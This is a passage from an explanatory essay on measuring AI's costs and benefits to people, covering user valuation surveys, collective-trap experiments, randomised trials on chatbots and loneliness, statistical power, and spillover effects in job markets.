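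Nobody has measured m for a real task. AI use has grown enormously since 2022, and the AI models have become much better. The game leaves out companies' options to filter their training data, pay people to write more, or keep an old model if the new one is worse. Baumann and colleagues answer that the early effects of collapse may be subtle and build up later, and they want companies to label AI-written text so that others can keep it out of training data. That seems sensible, but they also write in their abstract that adoption will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce welfare without intervention, which is a far stronger claim than the game can support.

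### Electricity bills near data centres

People can also pay for AI through their electricity bills without ever using it. A large data centre may need new power lines and generating plants, and a utility can spread part of the cost over all its customers. As an invented example, suppose serving a data centre costs a utility $100 million a year and the data centre pays $80 million. If a million households cover the difference, each pays $20 a year. But if the data centre pays $120 million, the extra money helps maintain the existing grid, and each household could save $20. Companies that build data centres and their critics disagree about which case is closer to the truth in a given place. Rising bills don't settle the argument, because higher fuel prices, storm repairs and replacing old equipment raise them too. Data centres also run video streaming, online shops and many other services,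 so it takes judgment to decide how much of any increase is due to AI.

### Benefits that users don't report

Externalities can also be good. If each of the 1,000 people in the first example made every other person 0.02 better off instead of 0.02 worse off, everyone would end up 29.98 better off. They would still say quitting would leave them 10 worse off, so their reports would leave out two-thirds of the benefit.

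Free software is a likely source of such benefits. The Ukrainian office worker who built a text-to-speech program with Claude could put it online, and people who cannot speak could use it without knowing that AI was involved. Open-source projects often lack decent instructions because writing them is dull, and a volunteer who gets AI to draft them helps every later user. AI can also send people towards a community instead of away from it. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2026 study which found that the AI answers in Google's search results raised the number of comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes.

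People tend to do too little of what benefits others, for the same reason that they do too much of what harms others. A programmer who has fixed an obscure bug with a chatbot's help might need an hour to write up the solution and post it. If the post saves 500 strangers ten minutes each, it saves them about 83 hours in total, but the programmer already has the answer and gets nothing for posting it.

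## What users' own valuations of AI measure

Users give up nothing when they rate a product well, so economists prefer to ask how much money they would want for giving the product up. Someone who turns down $100 to go without chatbots for a month must think a month's access is worth more than that. That value includes everything the person has noticed, such as easier work, free evenings and worries settled late at night, and nobody else can add those up. These valuations are the strongest reason to trust users' judgment, and on this evidence AI already does users a lot of good.

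Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, misses most of the benefit users get from AI because it counts what people pay. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a tax form they had given up on, they are better off and GDP stays the same. Economists call the missing quantity *consumer surplus*, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it.

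### The price of a month without AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates this surplus for the United States from surveys of 1,491 users of generative AI in July 2025 and another 2,000 in March 2026. The researchers offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and asked whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange.

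A single yes or no shows only whether a person's price is above or below the offer, so the researchers fitted a curve to all the answers, showing what share of users would refuse each amount. The median valuation is the amount that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, because each extra dollar a person would refuse adds a dollar to that person's valuation. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 gives the annual surplus.

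| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The surplus grew by almost half in under a year, mostly because users valued AI more and partly because the number of users grew by 17%. The 2026 surplus is about 12 times the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025.

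The mean is far above the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half would give it up for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. If each of that 12% is counted at only $500, they add $60 to the mean, or roughly half of the surplus. The amounts they would accept could be much higher, which would make the total an underestimate.

Other problems could make the total an overestimate. Nobody received any money or gave anything up, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. The respondents came from an online panel, and 44% of them used AI regularly. If panel members use AI more than other American users do, multiplying their average by 115 million inflates the total. Any mistakes users make about what AI does for them, such as overestimating the time it saves, also affect their valuations. Comparisons between the two surveys are more reliable than either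 total, since most of these biases probably affected both.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out companies' profits and any effects on other people.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Even for users alone, these valuations don't measure AI's total effect, because each respondent imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who harm one another by using AI, each user would require 10 units of well-being as compensation for quitting, although all of them would be better off if nobody used it.

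Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a way to measure the difference. They compare what a product is worth to someone when others carry on using it with what its existence is worth to them. These are the individual effect and the effect on users, expressed in money, and they are related like this:

value of the product's existence to a user = payment wanted for quitting alone + effect of other people's use on a non-user

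If other people's use harms non-users, the last term is negative, and the payment overstates what the product does for its users. If the harm exceeds the payment, the user is in a *collective trap*, in which they choose to use the product but would prefer that it didn't exist.

The researchers tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. Then they asked again, assuming every other participating student at the university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked what users would pay, or want to be paid, for all participating students to deactivate together.

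| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if others had offers too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| What non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

All the amounts are averages. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because a computer would draw an amount at random, and a student selected for the study would get it only if their answers showed they would accept it.

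By the formula above, the average user would be $79 worse off as the only student to leave TikTok than on a campus without it (55 + 24). Students who didn't use TikTok valued their own loss at $65, which is fairly close, considering that those who most mind missing out have probably joined already. Students would find it hard to leave by agreement because most users still wanted money to deactivate even if others were leaving (second row), so each would be tempted to go back.

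The method doesn't find a trap in every product. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users put a positive value on the apps' existence as well as on their own access, and only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where just over half of users would not have paid for everyone to leave. But only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, so some of those who would pay for a four-week break on campus don't want it abolished. The mass deactivation never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. Students in the Instagram and Maps experiments put the chance of reaching that target at about 45%, so most of them probably didn't treat the question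 as purely hypothetical.

About half of the users the researchers approached refused to take part, and those who refused may like social media more than those who agreed. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues looked for similar behaviour with AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). They asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child. Each parent answered for four cases: 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state using AI. One parent in 100 would receive either the subscription or some money, depending on their answers.

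The average valuation rose from about $17 when 20% of other teenagers used AI to about $28 when 80% did. The researchers told every parent that AI improves students' writing while they use it. They also told a randomly chosen half about the Turkish experiment, in which students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse in maths without it.

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
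| Average valuation of the subscription | $22.88 | $22.52 |
| Would prefer that no student used AI | 44% | 57% |

Parents who were warned became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they would still pay almost as much for it. This is consistent with a trap in which a parent who believes that AI weakens skills may still buy it so that their child doesn't fall behind, while hoping that schools will ban it for everyone.

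The result depended on what else the parents had read. In a second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, the researchers left out the sentence about better writing, and the same warning cut the average valuation by about $4.20, from $22.50. So parents respond to information about harm, at least when they haven't just read about a benefit.

Parents might also pay more for a popular tool because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. To test this, the researchers told another 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who read the higher number rated the chatbot no better, within the margin of error, and were about as likely to want a ban as those who read the lower one. Fear of falling behind is therefore the more likely explanation.

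The size of the effect is less certain. Parents answered for all four levels of use on one screen, which may have encouraged them to give rising amounts. In nearly every region the researchers observed, more than 70% of teenagers already used AI, so the answers for the 20% and 40% levels were unlikely to determine what anyone received.

When the researchers asked parents who wanted AI kept out of education why they let their own child use it, 20% gave reasons such as keeping up with other students, which was the most common kind of reason. Others said their child used AI only for hobbies or under supervision. These other parents aren't trapped, because they have found a use of AI they don't object to.

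### Which uses of AI could be traps

The trap argument applies to some uses of AI more than others. Suppose four people would each want $100 to give up AI for a month.

| Main use | Effect of others' AI use on a non-user | Value of AI's existence to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Translating letters from a relative | $0 | +$100 |
| Learning, and keeping up with colleagues | −$40 | +$60 |
| Competing for a fixed number of jobs | −$110 | −$10 |
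| Programming with free tools that other AI users made | +$30 | +$130 |

All four would give the same answer in a survey like the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Competition alone makes the answer too high but doesn't create a trap, since the gains and losses cancel. The job-seeker in the third row is trapped only because they also spend an extra $10 worth of time polishing applications.

Many common uses of AI have little to do with competition. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of American adults, 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question, 30% to get health advice and 26% to translate something. Someone who uses AI to understand a letter from the hospital benefits just as much if the neighbours do the same. But 29% had used AI for work tasks, where some of the gain may come at a colleague's or competitor's expense.

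Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from over 200,000 American households and concluded that people tended to use ChatGPT for productive activities, such as education and job searches, rather than for leisure. This is more reason to suspect competition, because job searches are largely competitive and education is partly so. A student who learns calculus has learned it whatever their classmates do, but a selective university has a limited number of places.

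Usage counts don't show which uses people value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used AI for work had a median valuation about $9 a month higher than otherwise similar users who didn't. People who used it to find information or get technical help also valued it more, but using it for writing made no detectable difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that cover letters create a trap, although the survey grouped all kinds of writing together.

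Repeating the TikTok experiment with chatbots would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could offer everyone in a company or on a university course real money to give up AI, first individually and then as a group. They could ask separately about essays, job applications and translation, because a student might want everyone to stop using AI for essays but keep it for translation.

For now, the closest substitute is a YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *It's not just you*. In the poll, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, as did 55% of those aged 18 to 24. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, and the published figures don't separate users from non-users. Some of the 42% may never have used a chatbot, and others may object to data centres or to the companies involved. The poll also doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, so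 people who would mildly prefer a world without AI could outnumber those who depend on it.

### Opinions about other people

People judge chatbots' effects on others more harshly than the effects on themselves. In June 2026 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who turn to them for support with loneliness. More thought they hurt (39%) than helped (19%) (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Opinion was similar on depression (36% to 17%) and more evenly divided on stress (29% to 22%), and about three in ten people weren't sure.

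In the same survey, 95% of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) covers emotional support instead, through a poll in which 496 Americans described their own loneliness. Talking to chatbots had made it better for 10% and worse for 5%, while 45% said it had made no difference and the other 40% had never talked to one. Views about the effect on other people were reversed, with roughly twice as many respondents seeing harm as benefit.

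Both sets of answers could be right. People who seek support from a chatbot may be lonelier and more vulnerable than the average person who has talked to one. Alternatively, users may miss harm to themselves, or the public may be generalising from a few terrible cases in the news.

Pew found a similar contrast in a broader survey in February 2026. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots made them more productive and 5% said less productive, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*. But only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one, as Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports.

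These opinions don't measure aggregate harm any better than satisfied users' reports do. None of the respondents has seen how lonely Americans would be this year without chatbots. The percentage of people who hold an opinion also doesn't show how large the effects are. If chatbots badly hurt one lonely person in 50 and slightly helped the rest, the total effect would depend on the size of the harm and the benefit, which Pew didn't ask about and respondents couldn't have known.

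General attitudes to AI may also influence the answers. Asian American adults, who tend to be more optimistic about AI, were the only ethnic group in which more people thought chatbots helped with loneliness than hurt (37% to 25%). Chatbots might affect that group differently, but the survey can't show whether they do.

A student who says they would pay to get TikTok off campus is describing their own welfare, so their answer is some evidence about it, but someone who thinks chatbots hurt lonely people is guessing about other people's welfare.

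### How large the missing costs would have to be

Valuations show roughly what users think they would lose if they alone lost access to AI. This is relevant to a school considering whether to take AI away from its own students while other schools keep it. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', which suggests that regular users would lose more.

They can also show how large the costs to other people would have to be to outweigh the benefits. As before, the population effect per head is the share of users times the individual effect, plus the average effect on non-users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the share of users at 56% of adults aged 18 to 64, so the first part of the sum is:

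0.56 × $124.50 = about $70 a month

If the valuations are accurate, these adults are worse off overall only if other people's use of AI costs the average non-user more than $70 a month. If AI is worth only half as much to users as they say, the threshold falls to $35. The calculation assumes that users who quit would fare like today's non-users, and it leaves out AI companies' profits and losses.

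A cost of $70 a month is large, but students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 to have their campus go without it for four weeks. Economists don't yet have a comparable figure for people who don't use AI.

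## Experiments that assign or withdraw AI

Someone who uses AI for a month can't observe how that month would have gone without it. But a researcher can take several thousand people, ask about half of them, chosen at random, to use AI, and leave the rest alone. Because the choice is random, the two groups start out alike on average in loneliness, wealth, skill with computers, and even traits nobody thought to measure. The group without AI therefore shows roughly what would have happened to the other group if it hadn't been asked to use AI.

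Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a population of 1,000 scores 60 on a loneliness scale, the other half scores 40, and using a chatbot lowers anyone's score by 2 points. Chatbots appeal more to lonely people, so 300 of the lonelier half use one, compared with 100 of the other half. Users average 53 and non-users average 46.7, so the chatbot seems to make people about 6 points lonelier even though it makes them 2 points less lonely. If a coin toss determines who uses it, both groups contain about the same number of lonely people. Users then average about 48 and non-users about 50, a difference that matches the chatbot's 2-point benefit.

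Participants in an experiment also don't have to guess what the past month would have been like without AI. They only have to say how lonely they are now, and comparing the groups gives the average effect of AI. The comparison doesn't show how AI affected any particular participant.

METR's trials followed the same logic, except that METR randomised tasks instead of people.

### How many people it takes

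People differ so much in how lonely they are that a small effect of AI can easily disappear among those differences. If each group contains n people, the gap between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance error) of √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually call a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if AI had no effect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, they need the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in all. For an effect of d SD, this means:

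people needed per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

An effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, and an effect half that size takes four times as many.

Researchers can manage with fewer people if they survey each of them more than once. Someone who is lonely in January is usually still lonely in February, so a survey at the start accounts for much of the difference between people at the end. If answers to any two surveys have a correlation of r, and the researchers run one survey at the start and k afterwards, they can multiply the number above by:

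(1 + (k − 1)r) / k − r²

The table uses a correlation of 0.7, chosen for illustration.

| Effect to detect | One survey at the end | One at the start, one at the end | One at the start, four afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 170 per group | 90 | 50 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 450 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 2,220 | 1,240 |

### A month of confiding in a chatbot

One of the largest experiments on AI and loneliness took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, told a randomly chosen half of the adults in their study to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. These participants chose their own tool and talked about things like their feelings, goals and worries. The other half carried on as usual, including with any AI they already used. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according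 to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

The researchers didn't commit to a prediction. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, explains that daily conversations might help people sort out their feelings or might encourage them to brood. People might also feel more able to see their friends, or might talk to the chatbot instead. The researchers planned for 4,000 people in each group to finish, enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations.

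The people told to chat did use AI much more for emotional and social purposes. By the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they saw less of their friends and family.

The abstract describes these effects as "consistently adverse" but doesn't give their size. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 SD, so the harm could be real but too small for most participants to notice.

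Participants also rated how pleasant they found their personal conversations with AI. According to Osmonbekov, the group told to chat enjoyed them, and on average gave them higher ratings than the control group gave theirs. A company that asked these people whether they liked talking to its chatbot would have got good reviews in the same month that the conversations made them lonelier on average. (Osmonbekov also writes that they thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human. The analysis plan contains no question about that.)

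The instruction to chat made people use AI and also made them spend part of every day on their private concerns. If dwelling on worries makes people lonelier, keeping a diary might have had the same effect. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. A third group who wrote about the same subjects without AI would help separate the effect of using AI from the effect of dwelling on worries.

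People who choose to confide in a chatbot may also get more from it than people who do so because a researcher asked them to. The trial measures the effect of the instruction on everyone who received it, whether or not they followed it. If half of them had ignored it and been unaffected, the measured effect would be half the effect on those who complied. Dropping the people who ignored it would bring back selection bias, because those who keep chatting every day for a month may have been the loneliest to begin with.

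### Two weeks without AI

Most people who use ChatGPT don't confide in it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mainly for practical purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected from them were about relationships or personal reflection.

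The researchers randomly assigned 306 of these people to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319, the control group, gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages from any device. The table shows how the 14-day group changed relative to the control group.

| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
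| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD, just short of significance |
| Emotional state | No significant change |
| Broader psychological well-being | No significant change |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 SD |

In daily surveys, the two-week group also reported interacting with more people than the control group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked.

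Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or brainstorming with colleagues, when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Users would find the harm from losing these conversations very hard to report, because someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken gets a good answer and has no reason to think about the phone call to their mother that it replaced. Even after two weeks without AI, 42% of the comments that participants wrote about their social lives described little or no change. About the same share described an improvement, and 9% described worse or mixed results.

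The estimated effect on loneliness, 0.10 SD, is uncertain. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and although repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than that, the estimate only just reached significance. Such estimates tend to be too large, because a smaller estimate from the same trial would not have been significant. The researchers also used a different statistical model from the one they had preregistered, though an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results.

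Dropout could also have distorted the comparison. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The bonus may explain the gap, since people earned $80 for complying for two weeks and $5.71 for complying for one day. If the people who left the two-week group were like those who stayed in it, dropout could explain the whole effect only if the 82 people who left the control group had improved by about 0.4 SD more than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could account for part of the effect or be hiding some of it.

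### Adding AI and taking it away

In both trials, the people who used more AI were lonelier, but the trials measured different effects. The French researchers assigned personal conversations with AI to people who mostly weren't already having one every day. Zhao and colleagues had regular users stop all their AI use, most of which was practical. Confiding in a chatbot could be bad for people even if asking it for recipes isn't, or the reverse.

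Taking AI away may not reverse the effect of adding it, even for the same person and the same use. Imagine a driver who got lost on 10% of trips before buying a satnav and gets lost on 2% of trips with it. Ten years later the satnav breaks. The driver has forgotten how to read a map and now gets lost on 20% of trips. An experiment that gave the driver a satnav would have found a benefit of 8 percentage points, and one that took it away after ten years would find a benefit of 18. Both results would be correct, but only the first measures how much better off the driver is than someone who never had a satnav.

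Harms can also persist after a person stops using AI. Suppose someone stops ringing friends after taking up a chatbot, and the friends eventually stop ringing too. Taking the chatbot away for two weeks may not revive those friendships, so the experiment could understate the harm. It might also overstate the harm if people socialise more during those two weeks only because being without AI is new, and would stop doing so by the second month.

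Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not more among people who spent more time on it each day. They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, which an experiment on new users would miss. They also point out that such experiments will get harder to run as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks.

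Which experiment is more useful depends on the decision. A care home considering chatbots for its residents needs to know what happens when people start using AI, while a school considering a chatbot ban needs to know what happens when people stop.

### Who takes part and what they know

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people in a trial, but they may be unlike everyone else. To join the American trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In the valuation survey in the previous section, 12% of users wouldn't give it up for a month for $500. People like that would have turned the trial down, and they may be the ones who benefit most from AI or depend on it most. The French participants came from an online survey panel, whose members may be more comfortable talking to a computer than other people are.

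Researchers can't hide from participants whether they are talking to a chatbot, so participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, or feel better simply because they expected to. In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they have taken the drug or a sugar pill, so both groups have the same expectations.

In the American trial, such expectations could well have exaggerated the result. Many people believe that a break from screens is good for them, and people who have just earned $80 for taking one may be inclined to report that it worked. Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem. Participants also didn't report better moods or greater well-being, as they probably would have if they had only wanted to please.

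Expectations explain the French result less easily. People who found the conversations pleasant would be more likely to assume that the conversations were helping, which would have led the group to report less loneliness rather than more.

Nearly all of these outcomes are self-reported. Researchers have no better way to measure loneliness, because it is a feeling, and the scales use fairly concrete questions, such as how often a person lacks companionship. A count of dinners eaten alone leaves less room for interpretation, but reports about behaviour can still be wrong, as the American follow-up suggests. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

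### Smaller and shorter trials

Other experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no effect on it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community.

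Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their dealings with friends and family. But their scores on a separate social health scale were no better, although a group of 78 is too small to rule out a small difference. The METR trial found the same gap between first-person reports and measured outcomes, but here the outcome was itself measured by questionnaire.

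*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, some texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to be a supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and a control group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But only the students who texted with another student were less lonely at the end. The results don't suggest that Sam made anyone lonelier.

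Neither trial was large enough to find an effect of the size that Zhao and colleagues reported. The table shows what each trial would have an 80% chance of detecting if the researchers simply compared two groups' answers at the end. (The figure for Li and colleagues assumes that the three groups were of equal size.)

| Trial | People compared | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 and 77 | 0.45 SD |
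| Li and colleagues | about 99 and 99 | 0.40 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | 263 and 237 | 0.25 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues, as planned | 4,000 and 4,000 | 0.06 SD |

If Replika made people 0.1 SD lonelier, a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would have about a 90% chance of finding no significant effect. If Replika had no effect, the chance would be 95%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.95, so this null result should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether companion chatbots cause slight harm. It is better evidence against a large harm or a large benefit.

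Even a large experiment can't measure the overall effect of using AI if every participant uses it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that some of these assignments affected loneliness. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported that the assignments made no overall difference, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

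That last finding did not come from random assignment. People used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and one person for nearly 28, but the experiment did not assign those amounts. Lonely people may have talked for longer. Researchers who have followed users' loneliness for 12 months face the same difficulty. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues also reported that loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample. They warned that, without a group that had no chatbot, the fall could have come from holidays or the change of season.

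The clearest benefits come from the shortest experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that talking to an empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* adds that a chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. Because all the chatbot users knew they had talked to a chatbot, these differences make it less likely that they were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

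De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version, which 922 people completed. On four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after talking to the chatbot than the control group was, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an app company's review of the evidence. Moen also quotes the published paper's finding that people underestimate how much AI companions relieve their loneliness, so users don't always overrate AI.

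Relief after each conversation can coexist with more loneliness over a month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daily chat makes a person 0.5 SD less lonely for one of their 16 waking hours. Averaged over those hours, the benefit is about 0.03 SD. If the habit also leads them to see friends a little less, and this makes them 0.05 SD lonelier all day, they end up about 0.02 SD lonelier overall. They can feel the relief and know what caused it, but the added loneliness is too small to feel and has no obvious connection to the chatbot. If seeing friends less made them only 0.01 SD lonelier, they would be less lonely overall, so the short experiments can't show whether the habit helps or harms over a month.

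### Fifty jobs for a hundred applicants

All these trials randomised individuals, so at best they measure the individual effect. When one person's AI use affects other people, even a perfectly run trial can misestimate the total effect.

Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and a researcher gives AI to 50 of the applicants, chosen at random. The applicants with AI get 35 jobs (a 70% success rate), and those without it get the other 15 (30%). AI appears to raise a person's chance of getting a job by 40 percentage points, even though 50 people find work in total, the same number as would have without AI.

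Without AI, everyone's chance would have been 50%. Half of the 40-point gap is therefore a gain to the people with AI, and the other half is a loss to the control group. The control group is supposed to show what happens without AI, but here other people's use of AI has lowered its chances.

The gap also depends on how many applicants have AI. In the example, an applicant with AI is 7/3 times as likely to be hired as one without it. If that ratio stays the same as more applicants get AI, the results are as follows.

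| Applicants with AI | Chance of a job with AI | Chance without AI | Gap | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nobody) | 50% | (none) | 50 |
| 25 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 50 points | 50 |
| 50 | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50 |
| 75 | 58.3% | 25% | 33.3 points | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | (nobody) | (none) | 50 |

The individual trial would show a large benefit in any of the middle three rows. But comparing the first and last rows shows no change for the applicants as a whole.

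The loneliness trials have a milder version of this problem. Their participants were mostly strangers to one another, so they probably had little effect on each other, and the control groups were probably sound. The people the participants did affect were outside the trials. When a French participant stays in and eats alone, a friend may eat alone too. When an American participant who has given up ChatGPT phones a brother for advice, the brother may welcome the conversation or find it disruptive.

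If everyone in a town gave up AI, people would receive calls asking for help with things like recipes as well as make them, and loneliness might fall by more than the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues measured. It might also fall by less if people got tired of being asked. An experiment that withdraws AI from scattered individuals can't distinguish these cases.

### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can measure such spillovers by randomising in two steps. They first divide a population into groups whose members mostly affect one another, such as towns, and randomly decide what share of each group gets the treatment. Then they randomly choose which people in each group receive it.

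If every town were like the one in the table, applicants without AI would have a 37.5% chance of a job in towns where a quarter of applicants had it, and a 50% chance in towns where nobody did. The researchers could compare these two groups and would find a spillover of −12.5 percentage points on people without AI. They could also compare the total number of people hired in each town, and would find that AI hadn't changed it.

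In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment like this on a job-placement programme for young, educated jobseekers in France. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, jobseekers offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same markets who weren't.

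The gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of jobseekers who weren't offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit, although it would have looked like a success in an ordinary trial that measured only the initial gains.

The same design would suit AI tools for job applications. A platform could give a tool to a different share of workers in each type of job, then measure how many jobs get filled and how well the work turns out. Van Inwegen and colleagues instead gave a tool to randomly chosen individuals. A university could vary the share of students with AI access across its courses, which would show whether students without access learn less, or get lower marks, when more of their classmates have it.

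Randomising groups takes far more people, because members of a group tend to resemble one another and so provide less independent information. If 5% of the variation in students' results lies between courses, and each course has 50 students, the number of students needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD with one survey at the end would then take about 5,400 students in each group, spread over 108 courses, instead of 1,570. This larger sample would only be enough to compare courses where every student has AI with courses where none do. Testing intermediate shares of students with AI would take more courses.

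The experiment also has to last long enough for other people to react. Employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored cover letters once AI had made them common, but might not have done so during a two-week trial in a few job categories.

Some spillovers cross any boundary a researcher could draw. If programmers in half of the world's towns gave up chatbots and went back to posting questions on Stack Overflow, programmers in the other half could read the answers too.

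## Studies that follow the same people over time

Very few people would let a researcher decide whether they could use AI for a whole year. To study effects that take that long to appear, researchers mostly follow people who choose for themselves. Without random assignment, those who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't.

A single survey is the weakest way to test whether chatbots cause harm, because different causes can produce the same results. Suppose a survey finds that the people who talk to chatbots most are also the loneliest. The chatbots may have made them lonely by taking the place of friends, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely. Working nights could also cause both, by leaving people awake while their friends are asleep.

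Finding no link between chatbot use and loneliness doesn't settle the question either. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. But if lonely people use chatbots more, and chatbots make them less lonely, the two effects can cancel out. The researchers also identified problematic use (roughly, use that a person struggles to control) as a factor in loneliness. If heavy use becomes problematic and that makes people lonelier, a statistical model that accounts for problematic use may show no direct link between heavy use and loneliness, even though heavy use contributes to it.

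### Comparing each person with themselves

A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can ask whether someone is lonelier at the times when they use AI more. The simplest model is:
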